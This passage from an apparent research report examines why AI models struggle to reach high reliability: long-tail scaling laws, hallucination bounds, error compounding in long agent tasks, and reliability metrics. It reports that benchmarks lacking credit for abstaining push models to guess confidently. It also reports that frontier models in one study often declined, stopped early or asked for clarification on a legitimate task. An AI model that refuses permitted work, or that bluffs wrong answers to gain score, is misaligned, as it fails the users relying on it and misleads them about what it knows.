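*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows how rare cases can produce a power law. Its model ranks the kinds of case from most common to rarest, and case k occurs with probability proportional to k^−(1+α). A smaller α puts more of the total probability in rare cases. The learner only memorises, so it gets a case right if that case appeared at least once in training, and wrong otherwise.

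1. After n examples, the chance that a case with probability p has never appeared is (1 − p)^n. This is close to 0 if p is well above 1/n and close to 1 if p is well below it.
2. The learner has therefore seen most cases up to some rank K, where K^−(1+α) is about 1/n. This makes K roughly n^(1/(1+α)).
3. The remaining error is the total probability of the cases beyond K. Adding up k^−(1+α) for all of them gives a sum proportional to K^−α.
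4. Substituting the value of K gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

The scaling exponent is therefore β = α/(1+α), and adding a nine takes 10^(1+1/α) times as much data. The table uses Hutter's formula for the error, with the probabilities adjusted to sum to 1.

| α | β | Error after 100 examples | After 10,000 | After 1 million | Data for one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.69% | 0.07% | 100 times |
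| 0.5 | 0.33 | 20% | 4.4% | 0.94% | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 74% | 48% | 32% | 100 billion times |

At α = 1, a learner must cover about ten times as many kinds of case to cut its error tenfold. The rarest of these is 100 times rarer than before, so the learner needs about 100 times as much data. Most of the extra data repeats cases it has already seen. On average, 10,000 examples contain about 138 different kinds of case, and a million contain about 1,380.

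Without a tail, the learner needs far less data. If there are 1,000 kinds of case and all are equally common, the error after n examples is about e^(−n/1000). The learner reaches 90% accuracy after about 2,300 examples, 99% after 4,600 and 99.9% after 6,900. Each additional nine therefore takes about 2,300 more examples, instead of multiplying the data needed by a constant factor. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws this contrast for learning in general, where improvement is exponential in a uniform environment and follows a power law when rare situations form a heavy tail.

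Even perfect data selection wouldn't remove the problem. If a developer could collect exactly one example of each kind of case, starting with the most common, the error would fall as n^−α. The factor by which the data must grow for each tenfold cut in error would then be ten times smaller. At α = 1 it would fall from 100 to 10, but at α = 0.1 it would only fall from 100 billion to 10 billion.

Hutter's learner can't generalise, so it is a poor model of a neural network. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, get the same exponent from more realistic assumptions. They replace cases with skills and pieces of knowledge, such as how to add numbers or what a particular abbreviation means. In their model, the network learns the most frequently used skills first and needs a minimum number of examples for each. If the skills' frequencies follow the same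 power law, the loss above its floor again falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(1+α). If every skill also needs the same number of parameters, the exponent for parameters is α.

They tested this on small networks with 500 artificial subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the amount of data grew, the networks went quite suddenly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

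Real language models fit this theory less well. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, by their count, on about 10 million tokens. The models predicted many tokens almost perfectly. Most of the average loss came from tokens to which the models gave a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. But on most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of only one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills contribute to each of these predictions. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small skills can produce almost any smooth curve.

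The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, since α/(1+α) is always less than α. Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger exponent for data in language models. So the simplest version of the theory doesn't fit the best-known measurements, although a long tail may still be part of the explanation.

### The dimension of the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives small exponents without assuming any rare cases. It treats each input as a point on a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways inputs can vary. For photographs of a face, these might include the angle, the lighting and the expression. The network fits its training examples and fills in the space between them.

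With D training examples in d dimensions, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. How quickly the loss falls also depends on how well the network interpolates between examples. If it interpolates roughly linearly, its error grows with the square of the distance, so a squared-error loss grows with the fourth power. The loss then falls in proportion to about D^(−4/d). In 40 dimensions the exponent would be −0.1, and cutting the loss tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

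Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate another network whose inputs had a known number of dimensions, d. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into broader categories didn't visibly change the exponent, but adding noise to the pictures in a similar dataset did. This suggests the exponent depends more on the variety of the inputs than on the number of possible answers.

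The best remedy depends on which of the two causes produces the errors. If rare cases cause them, a developer can look for those cases and collect more of them, as self-driving companies do with unusual road events. If high dimension causes them, errors can occur wherever the training examples are sparse, and nobody can list what is missing. Training the network to ignore variation that doesn't affect the answer would then help more, because it lowers the dimension d. Both causes can operate together, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a single model that contains each as a limiting case.

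A newer experiment shows that some cases are harder to learn than others even when all are equally common. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in every class. A network with 22,000 parameters got 42% of all test images right but only 10% in its five worst classes. With 4.7 million parameters, the figures were 75% and 53%.

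The exponent depends on how a network learns as well as on the data. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compares networks that adjust their internal features during training with networks whose features stay fixed. On hard tasks, adjusting the features raises the exponent for training time from β to 2β/(1+β). An exponent of 0.2 becomes 0.33, so a tenfold cut in loss takes 1,000 times as many training steps instead of 100,000. Ordinary networks already learn features, so developers have probably had most of this benefit. Still, the result is evidence that changing how networks learn can reduce the training needed for each additional nine of reliability.

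### A theory of reliability limits

Majumdar's ceiling on reliability, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes, comes with a theory of how quickly scaling approaches it. The main scaling theorem in the paper is:

loss = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, α is here the exponent for parameters, and H is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. The larger of the two fractions sets the reducible loss, so adding data barely helps when the model is too small, and adding parameters barely helps when there is too little data. When the two fractions are in balance, the theorem gives the sum that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models.

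To derive the exponents, Majumdar describes tasks by how strongly their output tokens depend on one another, and splits these dependencies into patterns ranked by strength. The strength of pattern k falls as k^−ν, and its contribution to the prediction problem falls as k^−μ. This is another long tail, made up of patterns instead of cases. The data exponent is then β = (μ − 1)/ν, which becomes Hutter's formula if μ and ν both equal 1 plus Hutter's α.

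According to the theorem, scaling reduces the first term but does not change H. Part of H is permanent where the right output is a matter of taste. Majumdar's survey of benchmarks broadly fits this. On mathematics tests where the leading models' scores no longer differed much, the top scores were near-perfect, while scores on most writing tests had stalled well below the maximum.

For tasks that the input fully specifies, the theory sets no limit on how many nines of reliability a model can reach. It only implies that progress may be slow. Majumdar also proves a separate lower bound on the failure rate, but notes that it becomes trivial when the input nearly determines the answer. Many tasks that need several nines are of this kind, so the paper supports pessimism about scaling less strongly than its title suggests.

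The ceiling is also a share of information rather than a limit on accuracy. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, and the input always makes one of them 90% likely. The input removes about 53% of the uncertainty, so the ceiling is 0.53, but a model that always picks the likelier answer is right 90% of the time.

Several of the assumptions are open to doubt. Majumdar assumes that both the strengths and the contributions follow power laws, so a power law in the result is not surprising. Majumdar treats learning as a form of regression with fixed features, although Bordelon and colleagues found that feature learning can change the exponents. For long outputs, Majumdar assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, but a reasoning model can correct an error before giving its final answer. The paper also includes little numerical testing. Majumdar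 infers a quantity that describes the network's design from published exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, but doesn't measure it separately. Majumdar acknowledges that researchers can't directly observe the ceiling or the dependencies.

### Facts that appear only once

When a language model lacks a rare fact, it often produces a fluent false statement, known as a hallucination, instead of expressing uncertainty, according to the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

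Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training. The proof builds on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how often people will ask about facts that never appeared there.

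Hutter's model also connects error to examples seen only once. Their expected share of a training set of size n exactly equals the expected error after n − 1 examples, so both fall along the same slow power law as the data grow.

In full, the bound on the error rate is:

error ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, W is 364. With s at 20%, the bound before subtracting δ is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million.

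The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often things are true, as a good weather forecaster does. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), needed stronger assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

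A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, since "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text poorly, so pre-training alone wouldn't produce it. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models, and argue that it holds only for those that have had only pre-training.

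Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

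Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain, while a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

Abstaining helps most when the user can get the answer elsewhere. A model that abstains has still failed someone who needs an answer, though it usually does less harm than if it had confidently given a false one. Removing rare facts from the training data would be a poor solution, because the model would have no chance of learning them. It might also reduce the model's capacity for discovery, since *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* found a positive association between that capacity and facts that occur exactly once.

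### Do models have to see every case?

Defenders of scaling can object that these counts overlook the purpose of learning, which is to handle cases that weren't in the training data. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every pair of numbers. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D, using a procedure that works for any word, however rare.

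Theory supports the objection for tasks that rest on rules. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, contrast Hutter's model with data generated by nested rules. The learning curve for such data can be S-shaped, improving rapidly once the network has seen enough examples to infer the rules. A task with a limited number of rules can therefore have a tail that ends. But this doesn't help with birthdays and other arbitrary facts, which have no rule to learn.

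Many real tasks are somewhere in between, because they combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the work on concept counts, tested CLIP on images whose objects had never appeared together in the training data. Given a caption, CLIP placed the right image among its top ten choices about as often as it did for familiar combinations. Its success depended on how often each object had appeared separately, so it still failed more often when the objects were rare. The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, but in the best models it flattened as it approached 100%.

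Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a less favourable result. They generated 200,000 images that each paired an ImageNet object with something else, and measured how strongly the two words were associated in CLIP's training captions, adjusting for how common each word was. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points in the smallest and 13.4 in the largest. Pasting a small picture of something weakly associated with the main object into real photographs lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Extra training on pasted images reduced that gap to 1 point, but made almost no difference on the generated images.

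The two findings are compatible because Wiedemer and colleagues counted a success if the right image was anywhere in the top ten, while Qu and Xie required CLIP's first choice to be the right label. The stricter test is more relevant to reliability. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's analysis form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three. A developer can't collect examples of each, so much depends on how well the model generalises to combinations it hasn't seen.

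## How do small errors add up over a long task?

The error rates so far are for single answers, such as one label or one birthday. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Each step therefore has to be more reliable in a longer task.

### Independent steps

Suppose a system succeeds at each step with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and one failed step ruins the task. Its chance of completing two steps is p × p, and of completing n steps, p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 0.99^100, or 36.6%, of the time.

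Rearranging this formula gives p = s^(1/n), the success rate needed on each step to achieve a success rate of s on the whole task. To succeed 99% of the time over 100 steps, a system needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, on each step. While errors are rare, the chance of failing the task is about n times the error rate per step, so a task ten times as long needs a tenth of the error rate per step to keep the same overall success rate.

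| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this model in 2024 to argue against systems that write one token at a time. He reasoned in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that every token has some chance of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable ones. If those errors are independent, the chance that the answer is still right shrinks exponentially with its length. At an error rate of 1% per token, an answer has even odds of being right at about 70 tokens, and at 0.1% at about 700. A 10,000-token answer needs an error rate below 0.007% to have even odds.

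LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". When Fridman suggested that training might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can tune a model for the questions most people ask, but that there are far too many possible prompts to cover. This long-tail problem is a reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that errors pile up exponentially within an answer.

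*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) separates three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The third is probably the least realistic. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it.

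Even a modest ability to correct mistakes can greatly improve reliability over a long task. Suppose a system that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a system that is off track has a 20% chance of recovering. The share of runs on track then settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task is. Without recovery, it would be 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. This only applies to mistakes the system can undo, and an agent can't undo emailing one customer's records to another.

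Miranda's proposed test pairs the model with a verifier, such as a proof checker, that rejects bad steps. A verifier is an addition to scaling, so for this report's question it matters more whether models can fix errors without one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without an outside signal. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. These are old models, though, and correcting a finished answer differs from working in an environment that shows when something has gone wrong.

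The evidence on whether models recover from mistakes is more favourable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, compared transcripts of failed runs. Newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

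In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the first assumption instead. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the others become easier to predict as the text accumulates. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right. The whole answer then has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of error.

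But if 9% of tokens are key tokens at any length, an answer ten times as long has 900 of them and succeeds 0.01% of the time. The success rate falls more slowly, but still exponentially. To avoid exponential decay, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. That seems plausible for an essay that elaborates on a few claims, but less so for a ledger with 20,000 entries. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

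### The half-life of an agent

Tokens are a rather arbitrary unit for measuring the length of an agent's task, and tasks have no agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by how long it would take a person. Using METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and reasoning, he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

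If T is that length, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). To find the length at which an agent succeeds with rate r, set the two equal and take logarithms, which gives:

t = T × ln(r)/ln(0.5)

For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, this gives a task length of about 3.2 hours at a success rate of 80% and under 9 minutes at 99%. Each further nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

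The constant-risk curve fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR had used, with one adjustable number instead of two, but it didn't fit the human results. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant risk, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25%, which counts too few halvings), but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but the data also combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline in success rate even if nobody repaired anything.

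In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk reading, after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve. The Weibull curve adds a number k, so that the success rate becomes 0.5^((t/T)^k). Risk is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The reanalysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and k had hardly changed as models improved. For the same 10-hour half-life, the two curves give very different lengths:

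| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

If an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, it does better on very long tasks than an agent with the same half-life and a constant risk. But more of its failures come early, so the tasks it can complete with high reliability are shorter. It's unclear from the data how much shorter. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times as long, so he calls these lengths "deeply uncertain".

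The risk may not actually fall within a task. Imagine that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 20%. At the first step, the average risk is 10.5%. After 20 steps, agents have failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average risk among the remaining runs is 1.3%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it can't be ruled out from a success curve alone. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

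### Small gains in step accuracy

The compounding formula can also support optimism about scaling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H at which the success rate drops to s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

If a model must have a 50% chance of completing a task, raising its accuracy per step from 50% to 60% increases the feasible length only from 1 step to 1.4. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length from 69 steps to 138, and at 99.9% it reaches 693. A benchmark of short questions would show progress slowing sharply while the length of feasible tasks was growing quickly.

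Going from 99% to 99.5% is a small gain in percentage points, but it halves the error rate, which can take much more compute, as earlier sections showed. If the error per step is a power law in compute with exponent α, then H grows in proportion to compute^α. With the illustrative α = 0.3 used earlier, doubling the length takes about ten times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 2,200 times, the same as adding one nine. That compute might still be worth buying, since a customer may pay ten times as much for a task that is ten times as long.

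Sinha and colleagues then tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. To rule out failures of knowledge or planning, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

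All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones in both families, with no sign of diminishing returns, although each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law. This is good evidence that scaling in the narrow sense improves reliability as well as capability, because the models could all do the individual step.

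Accuracy on each turn also fell during a run. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were no more resistant. A language model learns to continue text in the style of what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

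Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step.

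Accuracy of 99.99% is impressive for a language model, but each step was a lookup and an addition, which an ordinary program does without error. The companies also trained these models with different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. None of the models is more recent than 2025, so current ones may well do better. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and may have to change its plan.

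### Do errors stay constant and independent?

Several studies from 2026 test the assumptions behind p^n more directly, and Zhao's is the best controlled. The task was a chain of calculations, each multiplying the previous result by one number and adding another. Each 48-step chain began with the same steps as a 24-step chain, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from what followed them in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before answering, attempted 100 chains of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48.

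Most of the extra failures occurred just before the point where the short task would have ended. In a repeat of the experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect, though they added only 144 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was reliable enough that Zhao had to double the lengths. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was then 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. If steps failed independently at a constant rate, the task's total length wouldn't affect accuracy on the early steps. But both are small open models, and chains of arithmetic differ considerably from an agent's work.

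Larger models also become less accurate with longer inputs and outputs when they don't reason. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had models work through long documents record by record, doing sums, sorting identifiers, looking up variables or rearranging tables. As the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% in relative terms, averaged over seven open models. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. Size helped little, as Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters ended only 3 points above the version with 35 billion.

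Many of these errors occurred because models lost their place. When Willette and colleagues removed the row numbers from the sorting task, accuracy at the greatest length fell by 64.3%. Models still produced correctly sorted lists, but the lists often contained the wrong items. Omitting one line also shifted every later line and made it count as wrong, so the errors were far from independent.

The models were instructed not to think, although thinking helped most in the work of Sinha and colleagues. The study also excludes the leading companies' closed models because in pilot runs they often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. It therefore provides little evidence about how well a frontier model would do with time to reason, though a customer who wanted the document would also count refusing or stopping early as a failure.

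In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models through 10,664 attempts at four synthetic tasks. In the task closest to an agent's work, the model had to follow a chain by calling a tool to reveal each next link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. If every link had the same independent chance of error, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 (0.87 × 0.87), but it succeeded 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, when the same calculation predicts 45%.

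Across the four tasks, a p^n curve still fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of error. The drop could instead come from earlier mistakes, since one wrong balance in a ledger makes later balances wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether each update was correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

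Cutting the history to keep the input short made performance worse in Mittal's experiments. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with a shortened one. So shortening the context doesn't help if it removes information the agent needs. The models were well behind the frontier and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. Their collapse at 16 links is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but the shape of the decline may carry over to longer tasks.

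Errors add up less dramatically on more realistic tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still succeeded about 80% of the time on the longest tasks. The study didn't include closed models, and a limit on the amount of text per run may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

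Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but this depends on how many short tasks a long task is counted as. Qwen3 30B, for instance, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. Counting a long task as four short ones gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. But their long tasks take a person at least 30 minutes and their short ones at most five, so a long task is at least six times as long. Counting it as six gives a prediction of 19%, which is below the model's actual rate. For DeepSeek V3, counting a two-hour task as 24 five-minute ones gives a prediction of 17%, but its actual success rate was 80%.

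The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs, so either calculation is shaky. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. Scores for partly finished work reflect this difference. They fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

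Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep declines to positively correlated errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But at the same average error rate, such correlation makes a flawless run more likely. Suppose 1% of steps fail on average. If the failures are independent, 36.6% of 100-step runs contain none. If they come in bursts of ten, a burst starts at only about one step in 1,000, and about 90% of runs contain none. Willette and colleagues' results show such clustering. If errors were independent, getting 55.4% of records correct would leave almost no long document free of mistakes, but DeepSeek V4 Flash got 17.1% of them completely right. For success to fall faster than p^n, the error rate must be higher in longer tasks, as Zhao found.

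### Consequences for scaling

An error rate that rises with length makes the pessimistic case stronger. If the error rate per step grows in proportion to the number of steps, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the number of steps. A task ten times as long then needs two more nines per step instead of one, which at α = 0.3 means about 4.6 million times the compute instead of 2,200. Scaling may also slow the rise in the error rate, since the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested held up well over 100 turns when given a correct history. Reasoning also stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones in their tests, but Zhao's models reasoned and still lost accuracy on the longer tasks. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task, but this requires an outside check that the value is correct.

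Repair has the opposite effect, which can be larger because repair can stop the success rate from falling at all as tasks get longer. This favours scaling in the broad sense, as long as the agent can detect and undo its mistakes. Where it can't, the p^n model remains a reasonable approximation, and for every tenfold increase in task length, the error rate per step must fall at least tenfold to keep the same success rate.

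Clustered errors are also somewhat good for scaling, because the same average error rate then spoils fewer runs. But if the errors cluster in particular kinds of task, customers who need those tasks will keep getting wrong results. This clustering occurred in table rearrangement, where DeepSeek V4 Flash got only 26% of the records right at the greatest length. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect, making agents succeed more often on very long tasks, and less often on short ones, than a constant risk would predict from the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours may therefore still fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person half a minute.

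## Are newer models more reliable, or only more capable?

Developers usually announce a new model with higher benchmark scores than its predecessor's. Most of those scores come from a single attempt at each task, so readers can't tell from them whether the model can do new tasks or does old ones more consistently. In 2026 a few groups tested this on a large scale by running the same tasks several times.

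*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models of different sizes and generations, up to GPT-4. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger and more heavily tuned ones tended to give wrong answers that looked sensible. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. The larger models were, however, less sensitive to how a question was worded.

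### Scoring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They broke these down into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike | Average of three scores, for outcomes, actions, and cost or time |
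| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with small disturbances | Accuracy with the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence fits its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

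For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two agents with 60% accuracy in the earlier example, agent A scores 1 because it always solves the same six tasks, while agent B scores 0.04 because it has a 60% chance of solving each task.

The robustness tests include technical faults such as timeouts, harmless changes to the environment such as a new date format, and rewordings of the request. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the request is reworded, the score is 0.9.

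The predictability score compares an agent's stated confidence with the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers also measure two components of this score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination is whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail.

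The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Under their safety formula, a 1% chance of the worst kind of violation gives the same score as a 4% chance of a mild one.

### Small gains over 24 months

The Princeton group ran 15 models on τ-bench's airline customer service tasks and on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that take several steps of reasoning and research. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models from different companies had similar scores, so the pattern wasn't limited to one developer. The study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

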